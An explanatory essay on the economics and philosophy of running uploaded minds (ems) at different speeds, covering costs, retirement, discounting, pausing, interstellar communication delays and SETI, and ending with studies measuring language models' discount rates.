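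The proportional rule fails at very low and very high speeds. In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, Hanson estimates the upper limit from the speed of electronics. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs the time of 10,000 switches to work out whether a neuron fires, an em could run about a million times faster than a person. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, until at perhaps a billion times human speed no amount of money can make the em faster.

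Storage costs limit how slowly it makes sense to run an em. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that a slow em needs less computing than a fast one but just as much storage, so once storage is the main cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Based on present prices of computing and storage, Hanson puts the slowest sensible speed between one hundred-trillionth and one millionth of human speed. His middle estimate is one ten-billionth, at which an em running since the Big Bang would have experienced little more than a year.

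Energy complicates the rule slightly, because a reversible chip wastes less energy per step when it runs slowly. Running it slowly also gives its owner fewer steps for each month's rent. The total cost per step is lowest when rent equals the cost of energy and cooling, which is roughly how Hanson expects ems to divide their spending. An em that wanted to stay fast would therefore use more chips instead of running each one faster. For a short burst, it could speed up the chips it had.

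### Why a thousand times human speed

Hanson estimates that a typical working em would run at 1,000 times human speed. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so ems much slower than this would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, quotes him as saying that an em's useful career might last a subjective century. That career would take 37 days at 1,000 times human speed and a year at 100 times. In that year, an economy that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 100,000-fold. Ems much faster than 1,000 times human speed would notice signal delays when they talked across a city.

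Hanson bases the doubling time on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. It depends little on how fast ems think. Economies now grow slowly partly because workers take decades to raise and train, but factories could make ems as quickly as any other equipment.

This growth would look explosive to an outside observer, but a typical em would hardly notice it. At 1,000 times human speed, a doubling time of three weeks is about 58 subjective years, so the economy would grow by about 1.2% per subjective year, which is slow by today's standards. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

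An em that works with physical objects also needs a body that matches the speed of its mind. Small limbs swing back and forth faster than large ones, and a mind controls a body best when its reactions keep pace with those movements. Hanson therefore expects a body's natural size to shrink in proportion to its owner's speed, so an em at 1,000 times human speed would have a body a millimetre or two tall. Gravity would seem weak to it, because an object dropped from head height would take about 19 subjective seconds to land, compared with 0.6 seconds for a person. A trip across town in such a body would take so long that most ems would meet in virtual reality and buy physical goods made nearby.

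Ems that often talk to one another gain by running at the same speed. Hanson expects their speeds to clump at standard values, each about eight times the one below, and cities might divide into districts by speed. An em could still visit a faster group by renting faster hardware. A subjective hour of conversation with the next group up would cost about the same as an hour at the em's usual speed, plus the cost of moving, but would take an eighth of the calendar time. Hanson thinks the groups would become social classes, with the fastest ems at the top. If ems voted, they might weight each vote by the voter's speed.

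### Work that rewards speed

Speed is most valuable in work that is almost all thinking and whose parts must fit together closely. Two ems writing a large program together must keep explaining their parts to each other, while one em running twice as fast can write the whole program for about the same price. Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organization. If its staff ran at 1,000 times human speed, this em would need to run at about a million times human speed, the top of the range in which cost stays proportional to speed. It would avoid many meetings, but it would have to keep switching between tasks, some of which a specialist would do better.

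In other jobs, an em needs to be fast enough, but more speed helps little. According to Sandberg, an airbag's controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether a crash has begun, and electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. Faster electronics since then have mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

Being faster than rivals helps in races and negotiations. Sandberg reports claims that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and some of this comes at the expense of slower traders. An em that could think longer before each reply would have a similar advantage in bargaining. Since its rivals could also buy speed, all of them might pay for faster minds and end up no better off. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of the society he describes.

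Many jobs involve waiting for something outside the computer. Suppose a research project takes a person 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for cell cultures to grow. An em at ten times human speed finishes it in 46 days. At 1,000 times human speed it takes just over 40 days, and running the em even faster would barely shorten the project. The em would have to pause or find other work while the cells grew. Software testing can have the same problem, because some faults show up only after months of use by slower people or machines.

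Fast minds also get less information from each sensor reading. Sandberg points out that a sensor taking 1,000 times as many readings per second collects only a thousandth as much light in each, so the images are dim and grainy. A fast decision may have to rest on very little information, and waiting for more removes the advantage of speed. An em operating a harbour crane or a ship would probably do better to run slowly, and one dealing with biological humans would run at about their speed.

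An em might rest faster than it works. Suppose it works for 12 subjective hours and then needs 12 hours of sleep and leisure. At a constant speed, it is away from its job half the time. If it rests at eight times its working speed, it is away only 11% of the time, and its rest costs no more to run. One reader of Hanson's post wondered whether pressure to sleep and relax so quickly would cause something important to be lost. The em would still experience the full 12 hours, though it would find it hard to socialize with anyone who stayed at the slower speed.

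An uploaded mind can sometimes finish a long calculation sooner by waiting for a faster computer before starting, though this doesn't help if its rivals will publish first. If computers double in speed every 18 months, waiting saves time on any calculation that would take more than about 26 months on today's machines. Kennedy applied the same reasoning to starships.

### Retiring to a slower clock

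Hanson thinks that ems, like people, would become less flexible with experience, and that after one or a few centuries of subjective time they could no longer compete with younger minds. They would not have to die, because an em can cut its living costs a thousandfold by running a thousand times slower.

An em could retire comfortably on modest savings. An economy that doubles every three weeks grows at a rate of about 1,200% a year. If an em had saved enough to pay for one subjective year, and its savings grew that fast, it could run at about 12 times human speed on the returns alone.

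The danger is that civilization might not stay stable long enough in calendar time. If the em era lasted two years, a retiree running at a millionth of human speed would experience it as about one minute. Grace notes that even if the era lasted a thousand years, the slowest ems would in effect jump to whatever came next. It would feel like three seconds to them at the middle estimate of the slowest speed.

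In Overcoming Bias' *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts because they would be hard to talk to, slow to respond and of little use as allies. They would also struggle to protect themselves. A thief running at 1,000 times human speed would have almost three subjective years to plan for each day a human-speed retiree experienced. Hanson hopes ems would treat slow minds, including biological humans, much as people today treat pensioners, whom they rarely kill or rob.

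### Doubts about the forecast

Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He assumes cheap ems and then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields, usually with competitive markets and little regulation. Each step may be reasonable, but the errors accumulate. Some readers of his drafts thought nobody could foresee social change at all, or at least not among creatures cleverer than us.

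Some of these numbers are also better supported than others. The claim that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed follows from how parallel a brain is, and would hold even if many other parts of the scenario changed. The doubling time relies partly on a trend across three eras of human history, which include only two changes in the rate of growth. If the em economy doubled every five years instead, ems could have long careers at a much lower speed, and the case for 1,000 times human speed would be weaker.

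The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, objected on Econlib (2016) that the analysis tacitly treats ems as no less human than anyone else. He thought an author truly undecided about this would have spent about half the book on the lives of biological humans, and he estimated the actual share at about 2%. His objection mostly doesn't affect the economics of speed, because an employer would pay for a fast worker whether or not it had feelings. It does matter for retirement, because an em without experiences wouldn't benefit from a slow one.

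A reader on Econlib doubted that ems would be the cheapest way to do most jobs. He argued that nobody would run a copy of the world's best taxi driver in every car if simpler software could drive. The same argument applies to much more work if ordinary AI reaches human ability first. Hanson assumed that such AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which looks unlikely now. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The experts judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to be the first computers to have it.

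### Which clock to discount by

An em that discounts the future has to decide whose time to count. If it discounts at a rate ρ per subjective year and runs at s times human speed, a reward t calendar years away has a weight of

e^(−ρst)

At 2% per subjective year, speed makes an enormous difference:

| Speed relative to a human brain | Time for a reward to lose half its value | Weight of a reward one calendar year away | Weight of a reward 1,000 calendar years away |
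|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 days | about two billionths | practically nothing |
| 1 | 35 years | 98% | about two billionths |
| 1/1,000 | 35,000 years | 99.998% | 98% |

So one person could run two copies of herself at different speeds, and the faster copy could care nothing about next year while the slower one planned for the next millennium, even though neither copy's character had changed.

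Whether this is reasonable depends on why she discounts. If she discounts because she dislikes sitting through the wait, the subjective clock is the right one. It also fits if she cares less about her later self because that self will be different. Sandberg argues that the amount a mind changes threatens its identity, regardless of how long the change takes, and a fast em changes more in a calendar year than a slow one.

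Danger and interest, though, depend on calendar time. With a hazard rate h per calendar year, the weight becomes e^(−(ρs + h)t). If h is 1%, danger hardly affects how an em at 1,000 times human speed discounts the future, because its impatience amounts to 2,000% a calendar year. For an em at a thousandth of human speed, danger counts 500 times as much as impatience.

Differences in speed could therefore determine who gets rich. In Ramsey's society of families with different discount rates, the most patient family ends up with the capital. If every em discounted at 2% per subjective year, the slowest ems would discount the least per calendar year, and slow retirees might eventually own everything. Hanson instead expects fast ems to be richer, because their time is worth more. He also expects ems to invest through clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. A clan whose members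 ran at many speeds would have no single subjective clock, so it might well discount by calendar time.

### Pausing until the reward arrives

An em that discounts future rewards by subjective time can avoid the discount by pausing itself. If it runs at 1,000 times human speed, a reward one calendar year away is 1,000 subjective years away and has almost no value to it. If it pauses for that year, the reward seems to arrive immediately and keeps its full value, apart from the risk that something goes wrong in the meantime. An em on a fixed budget also loses no subjective lifetime by pausing, because it can spend the money it saves on running later.

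Sandberg and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for ancient civilizations sleeping until the universe is colder. The argument holds only if the pause carries little risk, the sleepers miss nothing good, and members who differ in patience all agree to it. A mind younger than these civilizations would miss more by sleeping.

The risk is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a fast em has savings for a fixed amount of ordinary life, which it can live through in very little calendar time, and a reward R becomes available after T calendar years. The em can live its ordinary life first and pause near the end, but then it reaches the reward after many subjective years and discounts it heavily. Or it can pause at once, and risk losing its ordinary life as well as the reward. If v is the value of a subjective year of ordinary life, pausing at once is better when

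R > (v/ρ) × (e^(hT) − 1)

With a discount rate of 2% per subjective year, the reward must be worth at least this many years of ordinary life:

| Length of the pause | Hazard rate of 0.01% a year | Hazard rate of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 100 years | 0.5 | 86 |
| 1,000 years | 5.3 | 1.1 million |

A safe em should skip a century for a good six months, while an em in more danger needs a prize worth most of a human lifetime. Impatience makes the jump more attractive. At a discount rate of 10% per subjective year, the 86 in the table falls to 17, because an impatient em has a stronger preference for the reward to be the next thing it experiences.

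Savings that earn interest give a further reason to pause. Let r be the interest rate per calendar year. An em that values each subjective year equally, apart from the discount, gains by slowing down as long as its savings grow faster than its total discount, ρs + h. Its best steady speed is therefore

s = (r − h)/ρ

If interest is 5%, the hazard rate 1% and the discount 2% per subjective year, the em should run at twice human speed. To pay for this from interest alone, it needs enough savings to fund 40 subjective years. If it has enough for only 10, it should pause for about 28 calendar years while its savings grow. In Hanson's economy, where returns are about 1,200% a year and the hazard rate is low, the same rule gives about 600 times human speed. Hanson reached a similar figure for workers by a different method.

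The formula assumes that an em can return to the life it left. If the economy doubled every three weeks, an em that paused for a year would wake to find it more than 100,000 times larger and its own skills worthless. Colleagues running at 1,000 times human speed would have lived through a thousand years, and might have spent its savings. A paused em can't renegotiate a contract, notice a fraud or escape a fire, so it needs someone awake whom it can trust.

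Pausing also doesn't help an agent that cares when things happen in the world. A doctor who wants patients to recover sooner gains nothing by sleeping until the cure is ready, because the patients are ill for just as long. The same is true of an AI that wants factories built by a certain date.

### Whether subjective time is what matters

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose the moral principle that, when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. On this principle, an hour of pain for an upload running at 1,000 times human speed is as bad as about six weeks of similar pain for a person. A two-year prison sentence served at that speed would amount to 2,000 subjective years of punishment.

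Two thought experiments in Conitzer's *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (2020) support a similar view about what people should want for themselves. In one, a patient with an incurable illness must choose between two drugs that bring on a coma full of wonderful dreams. The second drug keeps the patient alive twice as long but halves the speed of the brain, so the patient has the same number of dreams. In the other, travellers choose between two spacecraft where time passes at different rates relative to Earth but life is equally full. Conitzer sees no compelling reason to prefer one drug or one ship over the other.

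To reach this conclusion, he has to assume that nobody can visit the patient, no cure will be found, and no new books or films from Earth will reach the travellers. If any of these were possible, calendar time would matter again because of what other people could do in the extra time.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against the principle. He first argues that if someone is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that it lasted five, the mistaken belief does not make the pain less bad. So if subjective length matters, it must be because of how long the experience feels, and he then asks what that feeling consists of.

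One theory explains felt time by the speed of thought. People in mortal danger often report that the world went into slow motion. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, outside events seemed slow because the student's thoughts were racing. Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving quickly at the time. Another theory divides experience into separate frames, like a film, and measures felt time by the number of frames. Mogensen does not think that felt time, measured this way, affects how bad a pain is either.

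His argument against the first theory is convincing for the student in the car, whose thoughts sped up while the rest of the body did not, but it is harder to apply to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. Everything in that mind speeds up together, including whatever produces the pain, and in one second it passes through all the states its original would in 17 minutes. Many people conclude that the upload suffers 17 minutes' worth of pain. Mogensen rejects arguments that rely on digital copies of experiences, but he does not claim to have shown that clock time is the measure that matters. He thinks that view is more plausible than it first appears, and he also takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself.

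Whether happiness should be measured in clock time or subjective time matters because slower ems cost less to run. A happy em at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per calendar year. If clock time were the right measure, a charity could therefore buy about a thousand times as much happiness with the same money by slowing everyone down to that speed. It could also relieve pain by speeding up the sufferers, even though they would go through exactly the same states as before. These conclusions are hard to accept. If subjective time is the right measure, a given budget buys the same amount of happiness at any speed in the range where cost is proportional to speed.

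### A thought paused for a thousand years

Counting only steps also raises a puzzle, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) quotes from earlier work by Shiller. Suppose an operator pauses a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. The experience might stretch across the whole pause, or the subject might feel nothing during it. Shiller also imagines a computer that takes one step every thousand years and stays idle in between, and asks whether its experiences would come and go.

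If the steps alone determine the experience, a pause between them adds nothing. The mind's next state is the same whether the pause lasts a nanosecond or a millennium, so the mind can't remember waiting. An em relies on this when it pauses to skip a wait. But remembering no interruption doesn't prove that nothing happened during the pause, since the mind would also fail to remember a stretched experience. The processor in an ordinary computer also holds still between ticks, so anyone who thinks a long enough gap would interrupt or stretch an experience has to explain why the short ones don't.

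Some philosophers answer that physical timing is part of what a mind computes. Campero and colleagues cite the view that correct timing is part of some computing tasks. For example, a program that steadies an aircraft has failed if it produces the right commands an hour late. They also compare a running program with its steps written out along a wall. The order of the steps is the same in both, but the text doesn't seem to carry out the computation in the same sense.

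On this view, a mind might need its steps to come at the right times as well as in the right order. Campero and colleagues class this requirement as a limit on how engineers could build a conscious computer, not as a reason to think they can't. How much it would restrict an em depends on what the timing has to match. If a mind only has to keep pace with its own body and surroundings, an em can run at any speed as long as its virtual world runs at the same speed. If experience requires the same timing in milliseconds as a human brain, a faster or slower em may have different experiences from its original, or none, in which case the same budget would no longer buy the same life at every speed.

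An em that was unsure could limit its pauses to dreamless sleep, when there would be no experience for the gap to stretch. A slow retiree can't take this precaution, because it runs slowly even while awake. At a ten-billionth of human speed, each second of its waking life takes more than 300 years.

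## How fast distant minds would talk to each other

Running an uploaded mind faster doesn't speed up the signals that connect it to other minds. Light takes 0.13 seconds to make a round trip between two sites 20,000 km apart, about half the Earth's circumference. A person would barely notice that delay. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as about two minutes, and one running at a million times human speed would experience it as 37 hours.

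| Distance | Round trip at light speed | Felt delay at 1,000 times human speed | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7 microseconds | 7 milliseconds | 7 seconds |
| 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 37 hours |
| Earth to Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 12 days | 32 years |
| Earth to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |

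### Why fast minds would be small

The same delay also affects signals inside a single mind. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures it with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is about 1 when a signal can cross the whole system in one step. A human brain is about 10 cm long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second and its neurons need about a millisecond per step, so its S is close to 1. One of Sandberg's imagined computers is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 km, whose parts switch in a trillionth of a second. Its S is about 40 billion, so each part takes tens of billions of steps while a signal crosses the ball. A piece of the ball would have to be about 0.3 mm wide to have an S of 1.

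Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at human speed could be 30,000 km across before signal delays forced it to slow down. By the same reasoning, the limit is 30 km at 1,000 times human speed and 30 metres at a million times. A mind as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to think roughly 10,000 times more slowly than a person.

Heat is another reason to run large computers slowly. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a ball of very small circuits that cools only from its surface. At full speed, its radius can be at most 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, each cubic metre gives off a thousandth of the heat, so the radius can be 470 km. The larger ball does about 30 million times as much computing. But a region whose parts can keep in step becomes only 30 times wider, while the whole ball becomes 1,000 times wider, so the slower computer is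 less unified.

A mind can exceed these sizes if its parts work separately most of the time. Sandberg points out that the brain already does this to some extent, since its low-level systems react quickly and its slower, higher-level systems step in when needed. A very large mind might have many more such levels. According to the post, the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to a civilization built this way, even though it would seem frozen to the civilization's individual members.

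The size of a computer is therefore weak evidence of how fast the minds in it think. On a mailing list, Keith Henson speculated that some distant stars have data centres with up to 400 times the Earth's surface area. Signals would need about 1.5 seconds to cross one, so he inferred that any minds there run at close to human speed. Zaiboc (2024), in *ETs/Aliens*, replied that such a structure could contain many small, fast communities that rarely talk to each other. A community that takes billions of steps between messages has to make most decisions alone, so in practice it is a separate agent, even if it began as a copy of its neighbours.

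### What it costs to send quickly

Sending a message faster can also take more energy. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how many bits per second a noisy channel can carry without errors:

C = W × log2(1 + P/(N0 × W))

Here W is the bandwidth in hertz, P is the received power and N0 is the noise power per hertz. Rose and Wright (2006), in *ET Might Write, Not Radiate*, use this formula to find the least energy a message needs. If η is the number of bits per second sent through each hertz of bandwidth, the least energy per bit, in units of N0, is

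(2^η − 1)/η

| Bits per second per hertz (η) | Least energy per bit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 102 |
| 5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.69 |

If a sender with fixed bandwidth slows from η = 10 to η = 1, the same message takes ten times as long to send and uses about 1% as much energy. Slowing further can save at most 31% of the energy used at η = 1.

The final value, 0.69, is ln 2. Ordinary thermal noise has a power of kT per hertz, so the minimum energy that must reach the receiver is kT ln 2 per bit, the same as Landauer's limit for erasing a bit. *The Andromeda Study* (2017), a design for a tiny spacecraft, cites 7.66 × 10^−23 joules per bit for a receiver with a noise temperature of 8 K. The sender has to radiate far more than this because most of the beam misses the receiver.

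Messerschmitt (2013) argues in *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* that interstellar senders have no need to save bandwidth. Bandwidth is scarce on Earth because regulators divide it among many users. An interstellar sender can lower η by using a wider band instead of sending more slowly, and the energy per message then no longer depends on how long the message takes.

Sending data more slowly still allows a smaller transmitter. Messerschmitt calculates that two antennas the size of the 305-metre Arecibo dish, 1,000 light years apart, need at least 0.4 watt-hours of radiated energy per bit. Sending one bit per second therefore takes about 1.4 kilowatts, while a million bits per second takes 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Real equipment might need 10 to 100 times more. At one bit per second, a decade of sending carries only 40 megabytes, but it adds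 just half a percent to the 2,000-year wait for a reply.

Messerschmitt expects people to want faster links with their own spacecraft, to control them and collect more data. Fast links are already difficult within the solar system. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) reports that the New Horizons probe took 15 months to send back 6 gigabytes after passing Pluto. If a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, had a 10-watt laser and a one-metre transmitter, a ten-metre telescope on Earth would receive two photons a second.

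### Messages written on matter

A sender could write its message on a solid object and launch it. *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization* (Rose and Wright, 2004) finds that this can take far less energy than radio "if haste is unimportant". A radio beam spreads out, so the energy needed per bit grows with the square of the distance. The energy needed to launch an object doesn't depend on how far it goes, but it grows with the square of the speed, so an object sent at a tenth of the speed needs a hundredth of the energy.

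If the material stores 10^22 bits per kilogram and travels at a thousandth of the speed of light, each bit carries about 5 × 10^−12 joules of kinetic energy. Rose and Wright calculate that sending a bit 10,000 light years by radio between two Arecibo-sized dishes would use at least 5 × 10^15 times as much energy. The object would take ten million years to travel that distance.

That figure doesn't account for shielding the message from cosmic rays or slowing it down at the other end. Rose, in *Cosmic Communications*, says these requirements reduce the advantage to about 10^8. Because even a short message needs heavy shielding, matter has the advantage at this distance only for messages longer than about 10^14 bits, roughly the text in the Library of Congress.

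In *Does ET Use Snail Mail?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak objects that the rocket would weigh far more than the message. He also cites the astronomer Frank Drake's point that the rocket would have to steer itself on arrival, since nobody could predict a planet's position so far ahead. Rose and Wright consider aim a small problem, but they estimate that an object would miss by 0.14 light years on average after a 10,000-light-year trip. That is almost 9,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so Drake's objection seems right for any message meant to reach a particular planet. Shostak adds that larger antennas or lasers would make broadcasting much cheaper, and that a laser message would travel 100 light years in a century, while a rocket would take 100,000 years.

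Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, find a narrower role for matter. They favour matter travelling at a tenth of light speed for messages of more than 10^23 bits between parties who can accept ten times the delay. But a telescope placed where a star's gravity focuses the incoming light makes light more efficient out to thousands of light years. They also expect damage to become a practical problem after about a million years. Rose and Wright's journey takes ten million years, although they allow for shielding by a rock three metres in radius.

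Apart from any energy savings, a physical message has the advantage that it can be read long after it arrives. A civilization can receive a radio signal only if it has a receiver when the signal passes. Rose and Wright imagine a star where a civilization appears about once in a billion years and lasts about a million years. For a 99% chance of reaching one, a sender would have to repeat its broadcast about 200,000 times. A single object in a stable orbit might do as well, if it survived and someone noticed it.

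### Settlements that drift apart

Stars move relative to one another, so settlements that begin as neighbours may not stay close. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) models a link with 16 two-kilowatt lasers and 20-metre telescopes, which carries 25.6 million bits per second over 3.2 light years. At a typical relative speed of 50 km per second, the two settlements would be about 160 light years apart after a million years, and the same equipment would carry only 10,000 bits per second.

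The drop would greatly slow uploaded minds travelling as data. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes of information. Sending 100 terabytes would take about a year over the first link and 2,500 years over the second.

Borisenko concludes that civilizations would keep founding settlements so that their closest neighbours stayed within about 30 light years. The 2,500-fold fall in the data rate follows directly from a 50-fold increase in distance, but this economic conclusion is much weaker because he bases the cost of the lasers partly on an intuitive guess. He also calls all his numerical results preliminary.

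Relays might also take fewer resources than new settlements. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) proposes strings of more than 100 probes between stars. If each relay has the same power and antenna size, dividing the distance into 100 equal hops raises the data rate 10,000-fold. But the signal arrives no sooner, and one failed relay could break the chain.

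### Colonies that can never call home

Between distant galaxies, the expansion of space eventually stops messages altogether. Olson treats the present radius of the reachable universe, about 16.6 billion light years, as a budget that both travel and messages use up. A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses R/v of the budget, and a signal home uses another R. The furthest colony that can report its arrival is therefore at a distance of

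R = 16.6v/(1 + v) billion light years

A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed can reach places up to 16.6v billion light years away. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilization that can ever signal home is 1/(1 + v)^3, which is half at about 26% of light speed. A reply has to cross the same distance a third time, so the share that can also receive one falls to 1/(1 + 2v)^3.

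| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share of the civilization that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 6% |
| 99% | 87% | 4% |

A civilization expanding at nearly light speed would have about 14 times as many colonies that can signal home as one expanding at 26% of light speed, so slower expansion would not keep more colonies in touch. The faster civilization would also have even more colonies that can't signal home.

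Even colonies within range of each other can exchange only a limited number of messages. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about 6 million light years away, could send at most about 2,770 in total if each message answers the one before. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the limit is about 70. If dark energy remains constant, only galaxies bound to each other by gravity could keep exchanging signals forever, which Dyson thought a society could do by sending them less and less often.

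### Shared goals and shared waiting

A civilization that can't send corrections to its colonies must decide their goals before launching them. Olson points out that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet, like the one Bostrom described, gains nothing from a colony too far away to ever send back an answer, so it should stop expanding at that distance. If each new colony instead has its own reasons to settle nearby regions, expansion can continue even as the colonies' goals change.

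Slower minds would find it easier to stay in agreement. Sending a message to a galaxy 6 million light years away and getting a reply takes at least 12 million years. Minds running at a million times human speed would experience that as 12 trillion years, in which they could develop different goals, while minds running at a millionth of human speed would experience it as 12 years. An agent that wanted its colonies to remain alike could therefore slow them down or put them to sleep between messages, if it could trust them not to override this.

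Colonies would need little communication to sleep until the universe is colder, because each could measure the temperature of the background radiation itself and wake when it fell to an agreed value. Enforcing the agreement would be harder. If a colony 6 million light years from its neighbours began using its resources early, they would learn of it 6 million years later. That is a tiny part of a wait of more than a trillion years, but it would give a fast-thinking colony time to prepare thoroughly for their response. Colonies that have permanently lost contact can neither enforce an agreement on one another nor take one another's resources, so coordination matters most within a group of galaxies held together by gravity, where messages can continue indefinitely.

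### Whether searches miss slow signals

If some aliens are slow or patient, people looking for them may be watching for the wrong kind of signal. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that searches favour signals that last from seconds to decades. People would probably not have the patience to observe for longer. One of the review's examples of a slow signal is a star that reddens over decades while someone builds a huge structure around it.

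A message can also be slow because its pulses are short and far apart. In one of Messerschmitt's designs, each pulse occupies one of 2,048 possible combinations of time and frequency, so it carries 11 bits. Each pulse is strong enough to detect, but an astronomer who looked only briefly might see nothing, or dismiss a single pulse as a glitch. Borisenko expects laser beacons that might shine for about a day once a decade. A brief look at a random moment would have about a 1 in 3,650 chance of catching one.

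Some astronomers already look for intermittent signals. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search for repeating radio pulses from an interstellar object passing through the solar system. Astronomers looked for pulses partly because a transmitter might switch off at times to save energy. Earlier searches of the same object for narrowband signals had found nothing credible.

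These gaps in the searches are not evidence that anyone is sending slow signals. Senders also have little reason to transmit extremely slowly, since Shannon's formula implies that they can get most of the energy savings by using a wider band. A mind that thinks slowly could store its message and send it in a burst. A steady radio tone that changed once a century might be easy to detect, though astronomers would probably take it for a beacon with no message.

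Other models suggest that searchers should worry more about brief signals. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) estimates that a civilization whose technology doubles every five years would be detectable for only about a century, and a faster-growing one for less than 20 years. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) simulates signs of technology with many lifetimes and finds that astronomers are likely to detect only the longest-lasting. Such a sign could outlive its makers, so finding one would not show that they had thought or acted slowly.

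Borisenko claims that a friendly civilization almost certainly exists within 100 light years, but he infers this from assumptions about economics and cooperation, not from observation. He also accepts that even 1,000 years without a detection would not rule out the beacons he proposes, because their owners might light them less often.

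## How today's language models treat time and resources

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to produce more. Companies turn it into an agent by letting it run code, browse the web or operate other software. Developers don't normally write a discount rate into such a model, so any patience it has comes from training. Researchers can study that patience by asking the model thousands of times how long it would wait for a reward.

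### A hundred dollars now or more later

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half of the runs, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A model that prefers $100 now to $104 in a year, but would wait for $106, has a rate of about 5%.

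The annual discount rates ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A payment loses half its present value when it is 18 years away at the lowest rate, or six years away at the highest.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
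| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |

The reliability score measures how closely a model's choices match those of an agent that always applies the best-fitting rate. A perfectly consistent agent would score 1, and one that tossed a coin would score about 0.5. Newer models tended to score higher. When Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate to use, 15 of them chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so mistakes in arithmetic explain little of the difference between their rates. (They did not give this test to Gemini 1.5 Pro.)

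Newer models were not always more patient. Anthropic's later models had lower rates than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Google's rate rose from 5.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% in Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Fish and colleagues also repeated the test on six models with 36 different names for the user. The model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in rates and the name for about 0.3%, which could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates differed between men's and women's names, in the same direction as in a worldwide survey of people's preferences. But changing a name alters a question very little, and larger changes can matter much more.

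### Why a short wait can look so expensive

Gemini 3 Pro Preview required a rate of 24.8% to wait one month but only 9% to wait five years. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) suggested that language models may discount hyperbolically, as people do. Another explanation, from Fish and colleagues, is that models require extra money for the trouble of switching to a later payment. In one of 20 runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose not to wait a month for $105. Its response cited the risk of never being paid and the value of having cash at hand, and added that an extra $5 was not worth the effort of tracking a future payment.

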